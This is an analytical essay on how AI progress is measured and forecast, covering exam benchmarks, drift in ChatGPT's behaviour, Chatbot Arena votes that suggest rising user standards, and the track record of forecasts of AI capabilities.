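The first stage of Brazil's bar exam has 80 multiple-choice questions, and candidates need to get half of them right. *LegalScore* (2025) tested 14 models on ten past exams. Twelve would have passed all ten, while ChatGPT 3.5 and Sabiá 3 each failed a different exam. Judged only by whether they passed, the models were nearly equal. On harder exams for legal careers, most of them scored below the minimum, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o would have come first among all candidates.

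Pass or fail results show only when a model first reaches the pass mark. Suppose that the best model scores 45%, 55% and 95% on an exam in three successive years. With a pass mark of 50%, the 10-point gain in the second year changes the result from fail to pass, but the 40-point gain in the third year doesn't change the result. Raw scores show the size of both gains, so researchers should always report them alongside the pass or fail result.

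Using a higher human standard only delays the point at which models reach it. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compared models with the top human scorer on Indian law exams. On four multiple-choice exams, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 25 to 77 marks below the top scorer, GPT-5 ranged from 14 marks below to 12 above, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top scorer on all four. The top human score is therefore no longer a useful target on these exams either. Written papers still leave some room to measure improvement, since all five graders gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a lower total than the best human candidate. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* documents a model that made no mistakes on an official Law School Admission Test, which leaves no room for later models to score higher.

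Passing also means something different for a model. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026) notes that people take the bar exam without books, while a model trained on large collections of legal text in effect has those texts available during the exam. A good result suggests that a person can also do the many things the exam leaves out, such as dealing with clients, but in a model those abilities may develop at quite different rates.

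Adding questions that people find harder does not reliably make a test harder for models. In the Tartu study, the chatbots often wrote complete, correct programs but failed short questions about concepts that those programs used. Models also predict human difficulty poorly. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) asked several models to predict how hard students had found the questions on a reading and writing test, and GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate their difficulty. Anyone who wants to distinguish between strong models therefore has to estimate difficulty from the models' own results, as item response theory does.

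Graders can also compare answers instead of marking them. Salinas et al. (2026) had law professors choose between pairs of anonymous answers, some written by their colleagues and some by two AI systems based on Google's models. Toohey (2026) reports in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* that 16 professors wrote answers to 40 questions on contract law, and that the AI answers won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. Researchers could repeat the test by comparing later models' answers with the same saved answers.

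Win rates also have a ceiling, but once a model wins nearly every comparison with the professors, later models' answers can be compared with its answers instead, so the scale can continue above the best human answers. The scale would measure what professors prefer, though, and they may prefer an answer because it is longer or better organised, even if it is no more accurate about the law.

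## The same product tested and judged again: changes in the model and changes in the user

Exam results show that successive models have improved a great deal, yet users have complained since at least 2023 that ChatGPT is getting worse. Such complaints can come from a change in the product or in what users expect. The software developer Willison (2023) thought people were probably just noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off.

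### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. One test asked whether a number was prime and told the model to think step by step. In the first version of the study, all 500 numbers were prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that accuracy on this test fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

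A model that calls every number prime gets full marks on a test that contains only primes. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes a check with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, none with a factor below 30. GPT-4's March snapshot nearly always called these prime too, while the June snapshot nearly always called them composite. The article concludes that neither snapshot could really do the task and that only the default guess had changed, which it classes as a change in behaviour rather than capability.

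Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added 500 composites drawn at random. The last row of this table follows from the other two.

| Numbers tested | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 primes and 500 random composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| The 500 random composites alone | 70.4% | 99.8% |

The March snapshot was therefore not just answering "prime" every time. But more than four fifths of the composites in the tested range, 1,000 to 20,000, are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so it could have reached 70% by spotting only these easy cases. The same two snapshots show a fall of 95 points, a fall of 33 points, or almost no change, depending on which numbers the tester picks.

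The clearest change was that GPT-4's average response shrank from 638 characters to 4, because the June snapshot did not follow the instruction to think step by step. That instruction had raised the March snapshot's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but it made no difference in June. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. In March it tended to write "No" first and then reason to the correct answer, but the "No" was counted as its answer. By June it reasoned first, and its accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

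A yes-or-no habit can't explain the drop on another test, in which GPT-4 had to count the "happy numbers" in a given interval. (A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.) Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, again because GPT-4 stopped showing its working. This is a real decline in the product for someone whose saved prompt no longer works, but it is weak evidence of lost ability, because a different prompt might have made the June snapshot reason as before.

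### Sudden steps between flat stretches

Two test dates are too few to tell whether a product changed gradually or all at once. Tu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ChatLog*, put the same 1,000 questions to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind the free ChatGPT, three times a day for 207 days in 2023. They measured the share of words in its answers that also appeared in reference answers, which is a crude measure of quality but is sensitive to change.

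The share was about 28% until March 23, then close to 30% until late June. On June 28 it dropped to about 25% and stayed there until the records end in early October. OpenAI had apparently replaced the model twice. When a product changes in steps, a monthly rate calculated from two dates depends mostly on whether a replacement fell between them. A tester would have found a rapid change between June 20 and July 5, but none between July and September.

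### An 18-month retest in medicine

*The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* (Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested the "GPT-4" option on the ChatGPT website in June 2023 and December 2024, using 191 practice questions for the UK's medical licensing exam. When the questions included the five answer options, the model's score rose from 168 to 179. Without the options, it rose from 130 (68.1%) to 156 (81.7%).

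The reported p-values are 0.027 for the first gain and 1.00 for the second. The second value can't be right, because it would mean that the larger gain was no evidence of change at all. McNemar's test counts only the questions whose result changed, so the evidence for a gain of 26 is weakest when as many results as possible changed. In that case, all 61 earlier failures would have become successes and 35 earlier successes would have become failures. Even a split of 61 to 35 would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so the gain without options is better supported than the first gain.

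The cause of the improvement is less clear. Web browsing was on in both rounds, and the questions and answers are freely available online, so the model may have become better at finding them. One doctor marked the free-text answers in both rounds and may have become stricter or more lenient in between. The website doesn't show which snapshot of the model produced an answer. The study is good evidence that the product did better on this exam, but it can't distinguish better medical ability from better search.

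In shorter retests, a model's total score can stay stable while its scores on different types of question change. Ozturk, Ergul and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, asked ChatGPT-4 the same 102 questions on day 0, day 15 and day 180. It got 93, 94 and 93 right. But between the last two rounds, its true-or-false score rose from 47 to 50 out of 51, while its multiple-choice score fell from 47 to 43 out of 51.

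Fox, Robles and colleagues had two AI tools judge how demanding 12 school mathematics tasks were (*Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment*, 2026). Google's Gemini got 7 right both before and after an update, but three right answers had become wrong and three wrong ones had become right. Coteach, a tool for teachers, fell from 9 to 6 over the same seven weeks. It returned to 9 when the researchers added eight examples with their classifications to the prompt. With only 12 tasks, chance could explain all these changes, but a teacher who relied on Gemini for a particular kind of task could have noticed a change that the total did not show.

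### Changes within a day or a week

Even a fixed snapshot gives different answers at different times. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, asked one snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The question, about batteries and light bulbs, had four options, and the model earned a quarter of the marks for each one it judged correctly. Over 6,930 answers it averaged 63%, with no upward or downward trend.

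Tschisgale and Wulff then used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into regular waves. They found six significant cycles, with periods from about 9 hours to about a week. Together, the cycles accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the three-hourly averages and made the score swing by up to 14 points. One possible cause is that companies save computing power at busy times, for example by sending some requests to a cruder version of the model.

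The cycles are less certain than these figures suggest. The analysis tested about 87 possible periods, each at the 5% level, so chance alone would produce about four significant ones. The three-hourly averages also varied about as much as chance would predict. Single answers had a standard deviation of 26 points, so averages of ten answers should have one of about 26/√10, or 8.2 points, even if the model's performance never changes. The reported figures imply a standard deviation of about 8.3 points. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest repeating the test on a model that runs on the researchers' own computers, where a cycle caused by busy servers should disappear.

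Whatever its cause, this much variation can distort estimates of the rate of change. If each of two tests can be off by 7 points, the difference between them can be off by 14. Over the 18 months of the UK medical retest, that is an error of about 9 points a year, and over a seven-week gap it is more than 100 points a year. Asking more questions reduces random errors, but not the effect of a busy afternoon, which could lower the scores on all of them. Tschisgale and Wulff therefore recommend spreading each test evenly over at least one full week.

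### Blind votes on unchanged models

Retests with a fixed answer key can't show whether users' standards have changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for such a change in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote.

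The researchers used 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, in which both models were fixed, meaning that each was either a dated snapshot or a model whose weights anyone can download. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Because the analysis compares each pair only with itself, the arrival of better models on the site can't have produced or hidden the rise. Fourteen pairs had votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, with at least 50 in each period. The share rose in all fourteen, and overall from 15.5% to 23.3%.

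Chen, Zheng and Zhu explain these votes with a simple threshold model. A voter perceives the two answers as having qualities q₁ and q₂ and accepts an answer only if its quality reaches a threshold r. The voter chooses "both are bad" when

max(q₁, q₂) < r.

Suppose the two answers have qualities of 5 and 6. A voter with a threshold of 4 picks the second, and a voter with a threshold of 7 rejects both. The second answer is still better, so a higher threshold can increase rejections without changing which model people prefer.

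In 2024, when voters picked one answer, they chose the stronger model's about as often at the end of the period as at the start. The estimated trend was 0.00 points a month, with a 95% interval of −1.9 to 1.9 points for the total change. Over the same months, "both are bad" votes on the same pairs rose by about 14 points. If voters had become careless, they would have picked the weaker model more often. The ranking was less steady in 2023, when the stronger model's share of votes that picked one answer fell by 9 points in the first few months, but only 8% of the votes date from that year.

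### Harder prompts or new voters?

Rejections could also rise for other reasons. Voters might notice more flaws in the same answers, which would lower the quality they perceive. Chen, Zheng and Zhu count this as becoming pickier too, because they can't distinguish it from a higher threshold using the votes. But the answers might have become worse because people asked harder questions, companies ran the models differently, or the website changed. The researchers repeated the analysis on different sets of votes to test these explanations.

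| Comparison | Monthly rise in "both are bad" votes (points) |
|---|---|
| All pairs of unchanged models | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy single prompts in English | 1.30 |
| Pairs of dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots | 1.41 |
| Pairs of models whose answers kept the same length | 1.16 |
| Within the periods between any two website changes | 1.03 |
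| The same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| The same voter judging the same pair again | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The lower figures for easy prompts and for some groups of models don't mean much, because voters rejected fewer of those answers to begin with. In each of the first five rows, the monthly rise is between 9% and 11% of the average share. If harder prompts were the main cause, the rise should have been proportionally much smaller on easy ones.

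The check on prompts still has gaps. A language model tagged each prompt for features such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. These tags and the other information about the prompt and conversation together explain only about 2% of the variation in votes. The records don't include the text of the prompts, so nobody can use them to compare verdicts on identical questions.

The "unchanged" models may also have changed. Only eight of 40 long-running models gave answers of stable length. One GPT-4 snapshot's answers got 4% shorter each month, while Llama 3 70B's got about 6% longer. Either companies changed how they ran the models or users asked for different things. The rise among the eight stable models suggests that such changes did not cause most of the drift.

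Changes to the website's code may explain a small part of the rise, since the rise is smallest within the short periods between them. But the share of rejections jumped no more at the 11 major changes than at arbitrary dates.

Returning voters became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote, so the rise did not come only from demanding newcomers replacing tolerant early users. However, the site identifies voters by their network address, which several people in an office or university can share. Some of the votes that seem to come from one person becoming stricter may therefore come from different people.

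Seeing a strong model didn't make people harsher in their next vote. This is evidence against a brief contrast effect and is consistent with people's standards changing slowly, partly through experience outside the website.

### Correcting for the judges with unchanged models

If all unchanged models seem to decline together in the votes, researchers can measure the shared decline on some models and subtract it from the results of others. For example, if the rejection rate rises by 10 points in six months for pairs that include one snapshot, and by 9 points for pairs without it, only 1 point of the rise can be specific to that snapshot.

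Chen, Zheng and Zhu made this correction for the 18 unchanged models that had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. Before the correction, 17 of them showed a significant rise in rejections, so a company that looked only at its own model's votes would almost always have concluded that the model had become worse. The correction reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

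Subtracting the common trend removes shared drift whatever its cause. Harder prompts would also affect every model, so the correction would remove their effect too. The result therefore shows that the drift was shared, but the case that it came from the voters depends on the earlier tests.

Websites that collect ratings can use the method by keeping a few old models available for users to rate. They should report the uncorrected figures as well, because users whose needs have grown really are less satisfied with the same answer.

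### The treadmill

The average rating of models on Chatbot Arena rose by 245 Elo points over these 15 months, so a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of comparisons in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Chen, Zheng and Zhu compare this to the hedonic treadmill, the psychological idea that people get used to better conditions and end up about as satisfied as before.

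By August 2024, voters were 17.8 percentage points more likely than in May 2023 to reject both answers from the same pair of models, so their standards may have risen. If the same shift applied to newer models, voters with the standards of May 2023 would have rejected both answers in only roughly 3% of the August 2024 comparisons. Measuring satisfaction alone would have shown no progress, although voters' choices between answers show a large improvement.

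The two shares are so close partly by coincidence. The monthly share fell as low as 13.8% in between, and it was highest in August 2024. Rejections jumped in the last week of the data, when traffic to the site also surged. Without that week, overall dissatisfaction would probably have ended somewhat below its starting point, but the rise for the same pairs would still be 1.56 points a month.

The votes end in August 2024, just before the first reasoning models, so they can't show whether standards have kept rising since. The voters were people who enjoy comparing AI models, and the general public's standards may have changed more slowly. The data also don't show that better AI caused the change. The average quality of the models rose in almost a straight line, so anything else that grew steadily, such as people's skill at spotting errors, would fit the votes equally well. Chen, Zheng and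 Zhu propose an experiment in which people use either stronger or weaker AI and then judge the same saved answers.

### Expectations when people know the model

Outside blind tests, people usually know which model they are using, and what they have heard about it affects their judgment. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people work with one of six models on three tasks, such as writing a message for a job application. A web page first presented the model either accurately or as a better or worse one.

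Before using the model, people who had read an inflated description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, while those who had read an understated one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but didn't close. The description didn't affect the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model they actually used. Changes in people's impressions were related to whether they felt the model had met their expectations, not to how good their work was. That relationship is partly built in, because people who say a model disappointed them will naturally rate it lower. Still, the experiment shows that publicity can raise a model's ratings while making its users more likely to be disappointed.

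Rising standards were probably not the only influence on opinion, because opinion did not become harsher for every company's products. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, studied Reddit posts about AI from October 2022 to December 2025. The share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. The share for Google's models also rose, but more slowly. For Anthropic, the share fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025.

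Users particularly liked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Anthropic's products may have improved faster than users' expectations rose. The people who post about each company may also have changed. Unlike the blind votes, the posts aren't all about the same fixed model, and they can't be used to measure how much any one person's standard changed.

*Trapped by Expectations* (2025) reports that frequent ChatGPT users were more likely than others to say that an AI system's answers met or exceeded their expectations. But on Chatbot Arena, votes from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 points more likely to be "both are bad". Both results can be true. People who like ChatGPT presumably use it more, so comparing frequent and occasional users at one time can't show how either group's standard changes.

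### What the public thinks AI can do

Regular users of a website for comparing models may adjust quickly, but the wider public's view of AI's abilities has changed little. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on a survey that asked in 2023 and 2026 whether AI does certain tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. In 2026, Americans still thought AI was worse at every task covered in both years.

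The share who thought AI was worse than people fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now think AI is about as good as people. The share who thought AI was better rose for only one task, helping students with homework, from 26% to 29%.

These changes are small for a period in which chatbots went from scoring below trainee doctors on neurology questions to scoring well above them. Many people's beliefs are therefore probably out of date, at least about tasks that resemble exams. Yet 70% of Americans now call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024.

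The survey doesn't prove this, though. Someone who knows how well models do on medical exams may still prefer a doctor's advice, because a doctor can examine the patient. Others may be judging AI by a free chatbot, and they may be right about that chatbot.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds wide gaps between experts and the public over where AI is heading, especially in employment, the economy and healthcare. These are mostly disagreements about the future, so they don't show that the public misjudges what AI can do today. Pollsters could test that by asking questions with known answers, such as whether the best models can pass a medical licensing exam, and repeating them every year.

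## The record of forecasts made a few years ahead

Forecasts about AI are easier to grade than beliefs reported in an opinion poll, because anyone can look up the answer once the forecast date arrives. Many forecasters start from a measured rate of progress and assume it will continue. Small differences in that rate lead to very large differences in the forecasts within three years.

### Three rates from one research programme

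METR has published three doubling times for time horizons: 7 months for 2019 to 2025, 4.3 months since 2023, and 3.6 months on the harder tasks it introduced in November 2026. The table applies each to a 27-hour horizon, the longest METR reported for a public model that month. In the table, a working year is 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 36 months | Horizon after 36 months | Time until the horizon is one working year |
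|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 35 times | About half a working year | 43 months |
| 4.3 months | 6.9 times | 330 times | About 4.5 working years | 27 months |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 1,000 times | About 14 working years | 22 months |

After one year, the fastest projection is 3 times the slowest. The gap compounds, so after three years it is 29 times the slowest. The projections differ much less about dates. They put year-long tasks between 22 and 43 months away, a factor of about two. Planners will therefore get a steadier answer if they can ask when AI will reach a given level of capability instead of how capable it will be on a given date.

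Time horizons of several years may not be meaningful. Cotra points out that most software projects are bundles of shorter tasks that a team can divide up, and few are year-long tasks in the way that fixing a simple bug is a one-hour task. Agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to make progress on projects of any size, though she expects this to work only partly.

### The tournaments of 2021 and 2022

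In August 2021, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks over the following four years. Professional forecasters competed for a $5,000 prize pool on each question. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 30, 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, they predicted 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far above the range the forecasters had thought likely. Their forecasts were more accurate on two tests of image and video recognition, though slightly too high on the one that uses pictures altered to fool the model.

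The 50.3% result on MATH came out on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the official result would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked too optimistic. The forecasters would still have been wrong about the following years, since they had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025.

Steinhardt made two forecasts of his own in July 2022 for the following June, and both results fell near the middle of his predicted ranges. For MATH, he listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better prompts, and estimated how much each might add. The result, 69.6%, depended on a rule against calculators. Within weeks of the deadline, GPT-4 had reached 84.3% with a tool that let it run code, so a forecaster has to predict the test conditions as well as the model's ability.

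Another tournament in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, brought together 169 people. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

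| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones, because faster progress in language models would raise all four results together. Their forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 of seeing all four results only if the results were independent.

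Superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about some technologies. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule either. These comparisons cover all 38 questions with known answers, many of which concern rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple rules, so they don't show that a simple trend would have predicted the AI results.

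### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a monthly survey of AI experts from universities, companies and policy organisations. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) published the first forecasts, from 339 experts, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's spring 2026 forecasts. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared many of the panel's forecasts, and some from other surveys, with what had happened by October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

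| Question | Forecasters | Median or typical forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Experts, 2025 | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on FrontierMath | General public, 2025 | 50% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest 80% time horizon | Experts, April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |
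| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The mathematics question gave as an example the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems selected in 2000. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. The median expert on the panel had given a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040, and so was surprised more by the date than by the event. But a quarter of the experts had put the chance below 30%, and another quarter had put it above 81%.

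Todd was on the panel and includes his own mistakes. In 2025 he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasters expected, but it had reached 40% by the end of 2025. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming-contest problems, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year early. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. He did better on the 80% time horizon, where his forecast of 6 hours by the end of 2026 still looked about right in October.

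Scoring forecasts before their deadlines makes forecasters look more pessimistic than they were. Results in 2026 can show that a prediction of 75% by 2030 was too low, but only results in 2030 can show that it was too high. Most of the rows above have this problem. The size of the misses still matters, because a 2030 forecast that results exceed by 2026 was bad however the other forecasts turn out.

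The time-horizon answers suggest that the experts expected progress to slow down. When the spring 2026 survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Their median forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year implies about 1.2 doublings in eight months, or one every 7 months, which matches METR's long-run rate. But the median expert did not expect an 8-hour horizon until 2030, which implies another 1.2 doublings over at least three years, or one every 29 months at the fastest. Every trend METR had published was much faster than that, though medians from two questions may not describe any one expert's view. The superforecasters, who had been the more pessimistic group in 2022, expected an 8-hour horizon in 2028.

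### Extending a trend

Todd gives two main reasons for his low forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated small gains at low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to the log-odds, almost as much as a rise from 10% to 20%, which adds 0.81. A rise from 10% to 12% adds only 0.20.

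A forecaster who avoids both mistakes still has to decide where the trend starts. The best FrontierMath score was 2% in late 2024, then 24% after OpenAI announced o3 that December, and 40.7% at the end of 2025. If a forecaster had assumed that the log-odds would rise as much in 2026 as in the year after o3, the projected score for the end of 2026 would have been 60%. Starting the trend just before o3 would have given 96%. The second projection is much closer to the 94% that models reached by September 2026, but a forecaster could not have known which one to trust from the scores available at the end of 2025.

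People who follow AI closely can forecast its progress well over a single year. Epoch AI reports on a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had heard of the survey through a newsletter or social media, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. As a group, they expected unusually fast progress, though they were not necessarily optimistic about its consequences.

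| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

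The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Some respondents had reasoned that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores start to climb. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held scores down, but OpenAI later found more faulty questions than earlier checks had, which makes it more plausible that they limited scores for a time. If that explains the error, the forecasters misjudged the test more than the models.

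The forecasts were further off for revenue than for any benchmark score. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and the revenue figure in the survey was also out of date. But tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19 billion.

Accuracy on forecasts a few years ahead doesn't show who is right about the longer term. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-run risks.

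### Revising a forecast after one surprise

Early in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research thought models could plausibly reach an 8-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over 2 hours. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he therefore lowered his forecast to a doubling every 170 days for the next two years. He gave only a 25% chance that models would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, which would require a doubling every 96 days. METR's November 2026 figure is a doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is closer to 96 days than to 170, so his revised forecast was probably too slow.

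Cotra, by contrast, revised her forecast upward. On January 14, 2026, the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave her slightly less than 20 hours for the end of the year. She raised this to 24 in case the faster recent pace was the true trend, and gave a 60% chance that the horizon would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In March she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

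The January forecast may turn out better than the March one. METR's longest reported horizon in November was 27 hours, close to the January median. But that figure comes from new tasks, which may give shorter horizons for the same models. Going from 12 hours on the old tasks in February to 27 on the new ones in November is little more than one doubling in about nine months, while METR found a doubling every 3.6 months on the new tasks. Either the 12-hour estimate was too high or the two sets of tasks are not on the same scale, so neither forecast can be scored reliably yet.

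Most people on the expert panel revised their views much less. The Forecasting Research Institute asked twice, about nine months apart, how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. The average rating rose by 0.20 levels among experts, 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.07 among the public.

### Predicting scores from training compute

Forecasters can also start with the computing power that companies will use to train future models. This computing power may be easier to predict than test scores because data centers take years to plan and build. Forecasters then need a formula to convert it into a score.

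Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested such a formula on several thousand models whose weights anyone can download. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated a high but achievable score, one that only 2% of models with the same training compute would exceed:

q(z) = y₀ + Lσ(a + βz)

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the number of calculations in pretraining, the first and main stage of training. The score rises from a floor of y₀ towards a ceiling of y₀ + L, and β sets how quickly it rises. At 10²⁴ calculations, for example, the fitted curve gives 54% on the hardest problems in MATH and 42% on the science test GPQA.

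The researchers fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, usually the following three months. If the curve still held, about 2% of the newer models would score above it. On four of the six benchmarks, the actual share was within 2 percentage points of 2%. Most models score well below the curve, so this result doesn't mean that the curve predicted each model's score to within 2 points.

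The formula failed on the hardest MATH problems, where too many newer models scored above the curve. By a separate estimate, the achievable score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on these problems between the earliest and latest models in the data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose only from 15% to 52%. Newer models of a given size are often trained on more text, so extra compute may explain part of the rise. Most of it probably came from better training methods, which the formula leaves out.

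The researchers also tested about 2,400 more models from April 2024 to March 2026, and the older curves mostly held, again except on MATH. This is encouraging for forecasts of knowledge test scores over a year or so. However, the main checks covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had already used, whereas a three-year forecast has to go beyond them. Such a forecast also depends on an estimate of how much compute companies will buy, and any error in that estimate carries over into the predicted score.

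On mathematics, the formula's predictions were wrong in the same direction as the human forecasters' predictions. Both were inaccurate when a new training method produced better results from the same compute.

### Forecasts that were too high

Some of the most famous predictions about AI expected too much. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website that grades prominent public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and judged four of them wrong:

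- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The fifth, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came true.

Five predictions are a small sample, and the site picks the most attention-grabbing ones, which are likely to be extreme. The verdict on Altman's prediction also depends on what counts as joining the workforce. Still, three of the four misses were about work. A model can pass a test long before it changes a job, so people who predict changes in jobs directly from test results will tend to expect too much too soon. Revenue, however, grew faster than even optimistic forecasters expected.

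Todd finds that AI company leaders have recently been only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. He estimates that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress speeds up dramatically within a few years. But the scenario's revenue figure was too low. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

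Anthropic's forecast is close to its deadline. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, as Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes. By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Recent results in mathematics make this less far-fetched than it sounded, but mathematics is only one discipline, and computers can check many of its answers.

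### Reasons to expect slower or faster growth

One argument for a slowdown is that companies have improved their models partly by multiplying the compute they use, and they can't keep multiplying their spending indefinitely. Greenblatt expected growth in compute to start slowing around 2029. He also saw signs that pretraining was producing smaller gains than before, perhaps partly because companies have already used much of the best available text.

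Reinforcement learning may face the same limit sooner. While it used only a small share of training compute, companies could increase it tenfold without spending much more overall. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total budget. On this argument, time horizons should return to roughly their old 7-month doubling time in 2026 or 2027. METR's November result does not show this slowdown yet. The study that projected success rates on written work tasks for 2029 also assumed a steady yearly gain, so such a slowdown would make its projections too high.

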